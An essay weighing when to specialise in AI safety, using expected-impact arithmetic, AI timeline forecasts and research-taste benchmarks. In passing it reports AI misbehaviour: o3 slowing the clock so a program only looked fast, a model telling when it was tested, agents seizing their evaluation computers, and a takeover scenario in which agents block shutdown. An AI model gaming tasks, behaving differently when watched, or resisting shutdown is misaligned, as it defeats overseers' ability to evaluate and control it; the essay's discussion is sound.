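# When to specialise in AI safety: short timelines, personal fit and individual influence after aligned superintelligence

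## The career choice and the three conditions it turns on

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical research, testing new models, policy, advocacy and the operations that support them. Specialising in it means committing most of one's working time and training to the field and giving up options elsewhere. The question of who should specialise arose mainly among people who choose a career for its effect on others. Many of them are part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in that movement, has supported more than 1,000 people in moving to work on AI risk.

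80,000 Hours hardened its advice in July 2026, announcing in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The job board's manager thought it quite plausible that AI would transform the world within five years, and expected experienced people to achieve significantly more by working on that. The manager also conceded that the other fields remain more tractable and that the new policy would leave out some people's best personal option. How much those concessions matter depends on the forecast for AI and on the person.

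### What people in AI safety do

Technical researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend, or to limit the damage when they do not. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* describes work ranging from empirical experiments on existing models, for instance to find out why a model gives the answers it does, to theoretical research that proves theorems about properties that would keep future systems safe. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, reported that more and more technical safety research takes place in AI companies and non-profits rather than universities.

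Testers find out what a new model can do and whether it would do harm. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez (2026) shows how hard this has become with the case of OpenAI's model Astra. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests proved little. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

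Rodriguez named some of the employers in a later appeal, *It’s still up to us in 2027* (2026). METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute test models. Encode and the Secure AI Project push for strong state laws in the US, and some government offices work directly on AI. Nightingale and the Midas Project tell the public what AI companies are doing. People come to such jobs from many backgrounds. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, whom Shapira (2026) interviewed in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, is a humanities graduate who spent a year as digital communications officer at the AI Security Institute and then became an independent writer.

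Most positions in AI safety are not technical, according to 80,000 Hours' primer *Why AGI could be here soon* (2025). Operations staff, for example, hire people, book rooms and arrange health insurance. The primer estimates that only a few thousand people work full time on the risks. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) gives a figure of about 400 for 2022, though one reader thought it missed dozens of organisations. By contrast, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development since 2010.

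Specialising need not mean a low income. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026) offered $125,000 to $145,000 for an operations job in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the *Opportunities Board*, a listing site for effective altruists, advertised a technical post in London with salary bands from £100,000 to £290,000. People who switch usually lose more by giving up their current work than by any drop in pay. A malaria researcher who moves to AI policy gives up what they would have achieved with more years on malaria, and their skills and contacts in that field become outdated. For someone starting out in academia, a switch will probably weaken later job prospects, according to 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career*. The 2025 primer is more reassuring. It says that five years spent learning about AI will most likely not set a person back, because most people can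 return to their old path. This is more plausible for a software engineer than for a junior academic.

### The events that matter

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd describes a more extreme case, in which people make all the discoveries of the twentieth century between 1900 and 1910.

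*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. In November 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of billions of AI agents that outdo the best humans at almost everything and think much faster (80,000 Hours, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026).

An AI system is *aligned* if it reliably acts as its designers or users intend. Todd describes a failure by o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 slowed the computer's clock a thousandfold, so the program only looked fast. This definition of alignment doesn't require a system to act morally, so one that faithfully helps a dictator is also aligned.

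*AI takeover* means that AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. For example, many agents trained to make money might run most of a country's businesses and come to treat any attempt to switch them off as an obstacle. If they blocked these attempts, the people who built them would no longer decide what happens.

*Timelines* are a probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives. Someone might put 30 percent on the next three years, 40 percent on the decade after that and the rest on later dates or never. Timelines are "short" when much of the probability falls in the next few years. The interview *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice* describes scenarios ranging from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades.

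### A rule for comparing careers

One formula is enough to compare the options:

**Expected impact = the sum, over all scenarios, of (probability of the scenario) × (value at stake) × (change in the outcome from one more typical worker) × (personal fit)**

It extends a simpler rule in 80,000 Hours' *What does a fulfilling, high-impact career look like for you?*, which multiplies how pressing a problem is by how effective the opportunity is and by personal fit. Splitting the sum by scenario matters because the same job can be worth a lot if AI arrives in 2029 but little if it arrives in 2055.

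80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines personal fit as a person's long-run productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of others likely to take that job. A typical worker has a fit of 1, and someone who gets half as much done has a fit of 0.5.

The change from one more worker is *counterfactual*, meaning the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, repeats Todd's example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would probably have taken the post, so the first one's true impact is less than 100 lives. This reasoning is easy to take too far, because the employer may find nobody else at that salary and the best candidate may be far better than the next, as 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015)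 points out. The runner-up is also free to do useful work elsewhere. Support staff have counterfactual impact through other people. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* mentions the secretary to the researchers on a COVID-19 trial that may have saved over a million lives.

Nobody can observe this quantity directly, so people estimate it from three properties of a problem: its importance, its tractability and its neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 and Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote a quantitative version in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's entry on it. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* states the three as fractions:

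- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ one extra person or dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels the percentages and leaves the good that one extra person does. Neglectedness matters because one recruit adds 2 percent to a field of 50 people but 0.002 percent to a field of 50,000. Returns also usually diminish because the first people to join take the best opportunities, as 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains. In the career formula, importance gives the value at stake, and tractability times neglectedness gives the change from one more worker.

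Suppose that 5,000 people work on AI safety and that doubling their number would remove 1 percent of the risk of takeover. One more typical worker would then remove about a five-thousandth of that 1 percent, or two millionths of the risk. If the risk is 5 percent, that worker lowers the chance of takeover by about one in ten million. If takeover would kill all eight billion people alive, this reduction saves about 800 lives in expectation.

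### Two careers, two scenarios

In this example, a person is choosing between AI safety and malaria prevention and has a fit of 1 for both. In the first scenario, to which the person gives a probability of 30 percent, transformative AI arrives in three years. In the second, it arrives in thirty years. The numbers are invented only to show how the formula behaves.

The safety worker is worth 800 lives in the early scenario, as above. In the late scenario, the field has grown to 50,000 people by the time it matters, so one more worker is worth a tenth as much, or 80 lives. For malaria, suppose 100,000 lives a year are at stake and one more worker saves a ten-thousandth of them, or ten lives a year. (Todd cites charities that save a child's life for $3,000, so this equals about $30,000 a year in donations.) Over thirty years the malaria worker saves 300 people, but in the early scenario aligned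 AI wipes out malaria after three years, so the total is 30.

| Career | AI in 3 years (30%) | AI in 30 years (70%) | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 800 | 80 | 240 + 56 = 296 |
| Malaria prevention | 30 | 300 | 9 + 210 = 219 |

AI safety comes out ahead, by a margin that modest changes can reverse.

**Short timelines** make the early scenario more likely, but they also leave a person less time to be useful. If the chance of early AI is 10 percent instead of 30, the safety total falls to 152 lives and the malaria prevention total rises to 273. The two careers break even at about 22 percent, and published forecasts of when AI will arrive differ widely. If retraining for AI safety takes a year, it uses up a third of the early scenario. Assuming impact is proportional to time worked, the safety total at 30 percent then drops to about 214, just under malaria prevention.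 So someone can be right that AI is coming soon and still be too late to help much by switching.

A person's expected impact scales with their **personal fit**. Someone half as productive as the typical safety worker can expect to save 148 lives in AI safety, and would save more by staying in malaria work, even though AI safety is the stronger field for an average recruit. 80,000 Hours says in *How to find the right career for you* that it would never recommend a high-impact job to someone who would be bad at it. However, people predict their own fit poorly.

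**Expecting a good AI outcome** can weaken the case for either career. The malaria figure in the early scenario is small only because AI is assumed to end the disease. Without that assumption, the malaria worker goes on saving lives for the full thirty years and the expected total rises to about 300, level with safety work. But if early AI would very probably be aligned anyway, so that the risk of takeover in that scenario is 0.5 percent instead of 5, a safety worker has a tenth as much risk to remove and the safety total falls from 296 to 80. An optimist may well believe both that aligned AI would cure diseases and that AI will be aligned without extra help, and has to count both effects, not only the one that favours switching to safety work. Safety workers could also try to improve what happens after a takeover has been avoided, if individuals still have any influence by then.

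These estimates are uncertain. The figure of 800 lives rests on an unmeasured guess that doubling the field removes 1 percent of the risk. The effect could even be negative. *AI safety technical research* lists the chance of doing harm as the most important downside of the career, since some experts think that other experts' projects make catastrophe more likely. 80,000 Hours considers a gap between two problems reasonably secure only when their scores differ by a factor of about 100, and the gap in the table is a factor of 1.35.

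People who give weight to future generations will think the table greatly overrates work on malaria. Todd notes that there could be a million generations to come, and a permanent takeover would deprive all of them of their future. With that much at stake, safety is the better choice under almost any timeline, and even a poor fit rarely changes that. Partly for this reason, Todd thinks work on AI risk is plausibly 100 times more impactful than work on global health. The question then is whether a tiny, guessed change in probability should carry so much weight once it is multiplied by an enormous number. 80,000 Hours is wary too. Its own scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, but it does not believe the true differences are that large.

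The formula also measures only a job's impact on others. 80,000 Hours separates this from personal fulfilment, which includes pay, hours and family commitments, and from other moral aims, such as a duty to one's home town. The philosopher MacAskill (2014) argues that personal sacrifices don't change how careers rank on altruistic grounds, but grants that a career could plausibly not be obligatory if it demands too great a sacrifice. A parent who would have to move their family to San Francisco may accept every number in the table and still reasonably decide not to move.

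## A call to move into AI safety for 2027

On 30 November 2026, 80,000 Hours published an appeal by Luisa Rodriguez, one of its podcast hosts, to people who think superintelligence might be only a year or two away and are scared. Some of them already save children's lives or campaign against factory farming. Rodriguez used to answer "maybe" when such people asked her whether they should move into AI safety. Now she sees little uncertainty about which problem matters most. She asks everyone who thinks they could do safety work to make a plan within the week and apply for several jobs before Christmas.

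The urgency comes from *automated AI R&D*, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems. Rodriguez sees signs that the leading companies are close to handing all future development to their own models, with a handful of people still involved. She argues that if progress then speeds up sharply, the world could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. By this she means that AI companies could have models that are smarter than people in every way, don't do what people want, and can't be controlled or switched off. She allows that there may be more time.

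For advice on what newcomers should do, Rodriguez turns to Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker. Zabel thinks most people should do one of three things:

- influence AI companies, as employees or as outside advocates
- influence policy that can move very fast
- do safety research that can pay off quickly

She adds that people already working at a frontier AI company may achieve more by speaking up than by anything else they do there. They lose that influence once AI can do their jobs.

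Nikola Jurkovic, who has worked on METR's measurements of AI progress, draws a harsher conclusion from a similar forecast in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026). Jurkovic argues that most non-technical people already in AI safety are following plans that are unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months. He thinks they should probably press AI companies to pause or slow sharply, or lobby California to make them do so. He would add lobbying in Washington only after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. If Jurkovic is right, moving into AI safety isn't enough, because someone who leaves malaria work to help plan a 2029 policy campaign would still see results too late.

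Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of the biggest funders of 80,000 Hours and also funds some of the groups she recommends. A grantmaker with many grantees in a field is well placed to know where staff are missing, so Zabel's list may well be right, but the funding makes Rodriguez's endorsement weak as independent confirmation. Zabel leads a team that looks for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon, according to her Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Claire Zabel*. Her list is therefore advice for short timelines, and readers still have to decide how likely those are.

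### From "not everyone" to everyone who can help

80,000 Hours had already shifted its effort in 2025 towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. When it announced the change, it called AGI by 2030 plausible and saw a chance to influence it before laws and norms were in place. It planned almost no new research on careers unrelated to AI. But it told readers to consider their own forecast, situation and fit, and said that not everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI.

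One reader objected that a short forecast was a reason to support other fields. If transformative AI was five years away, the reader argued, specialists in nuclear risk and biosecurity should be doing their most effective work right away, whether or not they believed the forecast. A staff member mostly agreed and said that work to reduce existing suffering should continue.

Rodriguez keeps part of the 2025 caveat by addressing only people who think they could do the work. But she now wants "literally everybody who can help", and she asks people working on other important problems to stop. She says they can return to those problems if the world gets through this.

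Between the two statements, the organisation's forecast changed in both directions while its values stayed the same. According to a note on 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the page referred to AGI "by 2030" through January 2026 and "within the next decade" after that. In the note, the organisation gives AGI a higher probability of arriving between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, with less than half for either period. So during 2026 it thought AGI would probably not arrive by 2030, yet later that year one of its hosts warned that 2027 could be the last year in which most people can make a difference.

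### What a month's delay costs

Rodriguez uses a calculation from Zabel. If 12 months remain and someone needs three of them to learn the field, find a role and get up to speed, they have nine useful months left. Waiting one month reduces that to eight, so they lose one ninth, or about 11 percent, of the good they could still do.

The result is sensitive to both inputs. With 18 months left, the far end of Rodriguez's range, 15 months are useful and a month's delay removes just under 7 percent of that time. If 12 months remain but retraining takes nine, only three are useful and a month's delay removes a third. The second case may be a better reason not to switch at all than to hurry, since the person would give up a year of their present work for three months of safety work.

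The calculation also assumes a fixed deadline, and nobody knows the date. A simple alternative is to suppose that the deadline has the same chance, p, of arriving in any given month. The average wait is then 1/p months. The person gets some useful time only if the deadline stays away during the three months of switching, so:

**Expected useful months = (1 − p)³ ÷ p**

If a person delays by a month, there is a chance p that the deadline arrives in that month and they lose everything they could have done. Otherwise, their expected time until the deadline is the same as before. The delay therefore reduces the expected total of what they can do by a fraction p, however long switching takes.

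| Assumption about the deadline | Cost of one month's delay |
|---|---|
| Certain, in 12 months | 11% |
| Certain, in 18 months | 6.7% |
| Constant monthly chance, average wait 12 months | 8.3% |
| Constant monthly chance, average wait 60 months | 1.7% |

Increasing the average wait from one year to five reduces the loss from delay by a factor of five, so the urgency comes almost entirely from the forecast.

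The percentages can also mislead. A month's delay reduces expected safety work by about 0.8 months when the average wait is one year and 0.95 months when it is five years. The loss is a larger share of the total with the one-year wait only because there is less work left. The month is also not wasted if the person spends it on something useful.

### What the forecasters expect

Much of the alarm in November 2026 goes back to METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Rodriguez summarises them in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better successor). METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. It ruled out extra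 computing power as the explanation. It thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

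METR's other November result concerns the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In March 2025 it was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Another year at that rate would bring it to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. What this would mean for automated research is unclear. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would let a company do without its software engineers.

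These forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo directs. Their November forecast, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, uses two milestones:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

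All the forecasters in the group expect the first milestone to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give the second a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Their estimates for the Superhuman AI Researcher differ by more than a year depending on the method. The earliest median, February 2027, comes from a model they adjusted to fit METR's result. Extending the trend in how much AI staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

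Kokotajlo's own forecasts have moved a good deal. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a 2027 AI takeoff in *AI 2027*, they considered that year the most likely for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Until November he put only a 50 percent chance on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. His model had also put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one the group now infers from METR's report at less than 4 percent.

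This surprise could mean that AI is moving faster than even the boldest member of the group expected. It could also mean that METR's estimate is too high, in which case the model was closer to the truth before the update. The forecasters have reached no strong conclusion about where their model went wrong.

Other well-informed people give somewhat later dates. Jurkovic's median for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. Rodriguez cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who recently suggested that AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of months. But according to Mowshowitz, Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, which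 could leave three years rather than one.

People who run AI companies also expect fast progress, though they have a commercial interest in saying so. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in June that if the existing trend continues for another year or two, it will probably produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter (Amodei 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*). An Anthropic co-founder, whom Rodriguez does not name, thinks AI could be improving itself without humans as soon as 2027.

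In his Hinton Lectures, three talks in November 2026, Christiano forecast a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, after which anyone trying to stop the AI systems would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He placed much of that risk late in the period, but some in the first 6 to 12 months. He said that no model can quantify the risk, but that it would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

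If Top-Expert-Dominating AI has a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, and a hurried path to it leads to takeover half the time, the chance of both is about 18 to 33 percent. Both inputs are guesses, made by different people, but even these alarmed forecasters' estimates imply that Rodriguez's point of no return is less likely than not on her schedule. A risk of that size would still justify an enormous effort to prevent it.

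These views are not all independent evidence. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced them more than any other source. Jurkovic also relies on it and has worked with METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the community is small, and that even within it most people expect such extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

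### The case for more time

OpenAI's own data point to a slower pace. Mother Jones reports that, on a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, even though many of its employees use AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. It adds that recent gains have depended on huge investments of money and computing power, which may not continue.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam makes a related argument from how people inside the companies use AI. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. He argues that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. Naam had much less evidence about Anthropic, which has published less detailed data,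 so his argument applies least to the company where METR found the acceleration.

METR's own tests show a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for automated research because choosing a promising research direction takes judgement, which is hard to train when success is slow to confirm.

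Another objection accepts that AI will keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They think laws, habits and institutions would still have years to adapt after a very capable model arrived in 2027. Slow work on institutional reform would still be valuable, as would work to help society withstand AI's harms, which they call the most neglected defence.

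This argument is strongest for hospitals, schools and courts, which take years to change how they work. It is weaker for the danger Christiano describes, because AI companies adopt their own models very quickly, and AI agents inside a developer's systems could do serious harm before most of the economy uses them. Much of the dispute about careers therefore depends on whether AI could gain control before the rest of society adopts it. If it could, slow institutions would give little protection and may even respond too late.

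### Someone who gives short timelines 20 percent

Rodriguez addresses people who think superintelligence *might* be a year or two away, which includes someone who gives that a 20 percent chance. But Zabel calculates as if the deadline were certain. Suppose this person gives 20 percent to a deadline in exactly 12 months and 80 percent to a deadline with a constant chance of arriving each month and an average wait of 60 months. Delaying by a month then loses 2 percent of their expected useful time. Even if each month of work is ten times as valuable in the short scenario, the delay loses only about 4 percent of the expected value of their work. That loss is small enough that they can spend a month talking to employers or trying a small project before they decide.

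Whether they should switch at all is a separate question. In the earlier invented comparison, a 20 percent chance of AI in three years gives 224 expected lives saved for safety work and 246 for malaria prevention. A personal fit of 1.1 in safety would close that gap.

A nearer deadline makes switching look worse. If early AI comes in 12 months and switching takes three, the person has nine useful months instead of 36. If impact is proportional to time worked, the safety total falls to 104 lives, while malaria prevention stays at about 242. Safety work matches malaria prevention only if a month of it just before the deadline does several times as much good as an ordinary month, or if the person gives great weight to future generations. Rodriguez assumes that the final months are unusually valuable, which Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* disputes.

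Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that people with the same forecast should prepare for different dates, depending on their position. Staff at leading AI developers and in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. An Anthropic engineer who sees a 20 percent chance of short timelines can raise a concern with managers next week without retraining. 80,000 Hours thinks operations skills transfer well, so an experienced operations manager may also be useful soon, although newcomers still have to learn the field and employers turn many applicants away. Someone who needs two years of training and sees a 20 percent chance of AI in 2027 should decide whether to start based mainly on the 80 percent chance that it doesn't arrive then.

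### If 2027 passes quietly

Even the AI Futures forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI does not arrive before 2028, so for someone who switches in January 2027, the year may well end without it. If it arrives in 2030 instead, they will still have a year's experience and better contacts in the field when it matters. Someone who was a poor fit and moved only because the deadline seemed close would lose more.

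Going back may be harder than Rodriguez suggests. The malaria worker in the invented example saves ten fewer lives because of the year away, and the loss grows if finding another post takes time. 80,000 Hours itself no longer lists the mid-career and senior global health jobs such a person would look for.

The pace of work is another drawback. Rodriguez writes that she would like to spend the year working normal hours and thinking about a second child, but will not. Many people could postpone such plans for one year, but they may end up postponing them for five if the expected date keeps moving back by a year. Repeated warnings could also reduce the field's credibility somewhat, although this risk is smaller if AI keeps making visible and startling progress.

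A quiet 2027 would not prove the forecasters wrong, either. Their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and a slowdown is one of the main things Rodriguez wants people to work towards. If companies or governments did slow AI down, the year could be quiet because that work had succeeded. So someone who switches needs to judge the forecasts by more than whether their dates pass, for example by whether AI is still speeding up research inside the companies and whether a slowdown is in force.

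Mowshowitz rejects plans that need more time than 2027 may allow, and plans that fail if the crucial events come later. A malaria researcher could keep a fallback simply by taking a year's leave instead of resigning.

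## A student choosing between starting now and training for years

A first-year university student who wants to work on AI safety can start now, with few skills, or spend years building skills that may come too late. One such student compared the two plans using made-up units of impact. In the first plan, the student would learn machine learning full time and try to contribute to alignment as fast as possible. In the second, they would stay at university, build foundations and perhaps help the field to grow.

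If timelines are short, starting now achieves 5 units, because the student contributes something despite competing with more experienced people. Training achieves nothing, because everything changes before the student can use it. If timelines are medium, starting now achieves only 2 units, because the student uses up their savings without gaining deep foundations, while training achieves 50.

| Plan | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Expected impact at 50% each |
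|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Train for years | 0 | 50 | 25 |

If p is the probability of short timelines, the two plans are equal when:

**5p + 2(1 − p) = 50(1 − p)**

This simplifies to 5p = 48(1 − p), so p = 48/53, or about 91 percent. Someone who is 80 percent sure of short timelines would still do better to train, with an expected value of 10 units compared with 4.4 for starting now.

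This result depends almost entirely on the figure of 50. If training achieves 10 units on medium timelines instead, the break-even probability falls to 8/13, or about 62 percent. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts before 2028. A student who accepts that range is well below the first threshold but may be above the second.

Todd's estimates give some support to the figure of 50. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, he guessed that someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government can help perhaps 10 to 100 times more than a new graduate. The student's ratio of 50 to 2 falls within that range. But Todd was describing someone who had reached a really influential position, and most people who aim for one don't get there. If one trainee in five achieves 50 units and the others achieve 2, the average is 11.6 and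 the break-even probability is 66 percent. Medium timelines may also leave less than ten years to reach such a position.

The estimate of 2 units for starting now may also be too low. People learn on the job, and someone who starts at 19 could be an experienced researcher or manager by 27. If that raises their impact on medium timelines to 20 units, and training averages 11.6, starting now is better whatever the probability of short timelines.

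### Discounting slow projects

Two scenarios can't represent the range of dates that forecasters consider possible. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan with a wide probability distribution over dates, because well-informed people still disagree about when AI will transform the world. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that many of them are wrong. Individual forecasters are also unsure. In March 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

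Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years. He doesn't think this uncertainty allows people to pick whichever date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. People also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until it is too late to do much.

Ord uses the example of writing a book to show how a wide distribution over AI arrival dates affects slow projects. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, including the time to find a publisher and reach readers. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. The book therefore keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have if AI were certain not to come first.

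The same discount is much larger for someone with an earlier median. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's March distribution gave a 28 percent chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later. A five-year project started that month would finish in 2031, partway through the next term, and keep about half its value. A project that produced results only at the end of that term, in January 2033, would keep 37 percent.

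Ord adds that a given amount of direct work may do more good now than later, because AI safety and governance are likely to be more neglected today. He thinks this effect sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late. The table shows how much better a five-year project has to be than quick work, first without this effect and then assuming that work today is worth three times as much as work in five years.

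| Forecast | Value kept by a five-year project | Advantage needed over quick work | Advantage needed if work now is worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 80% | 1.25 times | 3.75 times |
| Kokotajlo in March 2026 | about 50% | 2 times | 6 times |

Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after these adjustments. One of his reasons is that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He gives examples from his own circle. Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, has grown to more than 10,000 members. Allan Dafoe set out to found the field of AI governance about ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show that slow projects can achieve a great deal, but they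 are all successes, so a student can't learn from them how often such projects fail.

Ord's figures also predate METR's November report on Anthropic. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), recorded in July, he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. He also warned against choosing a plan that minimises regret instead of one that maximises impact. A student might leave university mainly because they would hate to be sitting in a lecture when superintelligence arrived, but that feeling isn't evidence that they would achieve more by leaving.

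### When AI learns the skill first

A student's training can become obsolete even if transformative AI is decades away, because AI may learn that particular skill much sooner. Many aspiring researchers already expect AI to write most of their code and hope their judgement will stay useful. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of that judgement, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from the results.

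Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. In each task, the model under test only describes the experiments to run. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs them and reports the results, which keeps programming ability from affecting the comparison. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip and 120 hours in total. They recruited 24 experts to work under the same limits with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt set the standard.

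The main score measures how efficiently a researcher uses computing time. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The score of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

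The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no significant acceleration. So the models have become much quicker at matching experts but have not pulled ahead of them nearly as fast.

Naam's objection to benchmarks also applies here, because the tasks have a fast and reliable score, run on one chip and need no coordination with other researchers. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient. With only four tasks, that drop is not statistically significant, and the experts never tried this harder version.

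*TasteVal* does not measure whether a researcher can pick a problem worth solving, which may be the most valuable skill a PhD teaches. It does show that humans are better at judging whether a result is real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

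Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented component in either the 540 model submissions they classified or the experts' submissions. Both the models and the experts mostly combined or adjusted published methods, so this evidence doesn't justify adding originality to the list of safe human skills.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the choice of research ideas more directly by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for guessing. The test has only 92 pairs, so 60 percent is barely distinguishable from chance. It also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposal would work.

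This human lead may not last until a student finishes years of training. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, found that eleven leading models were barely better than chance at judging research pitches in management, but that language models gained this judgement after further training on journals' past publication decisions. The method may work less well in AI safety, a younger field with fewer such decisions to learn from. Even so, a student shouldn't assume that people will still be better than AI at choosing good ideas in ten years.

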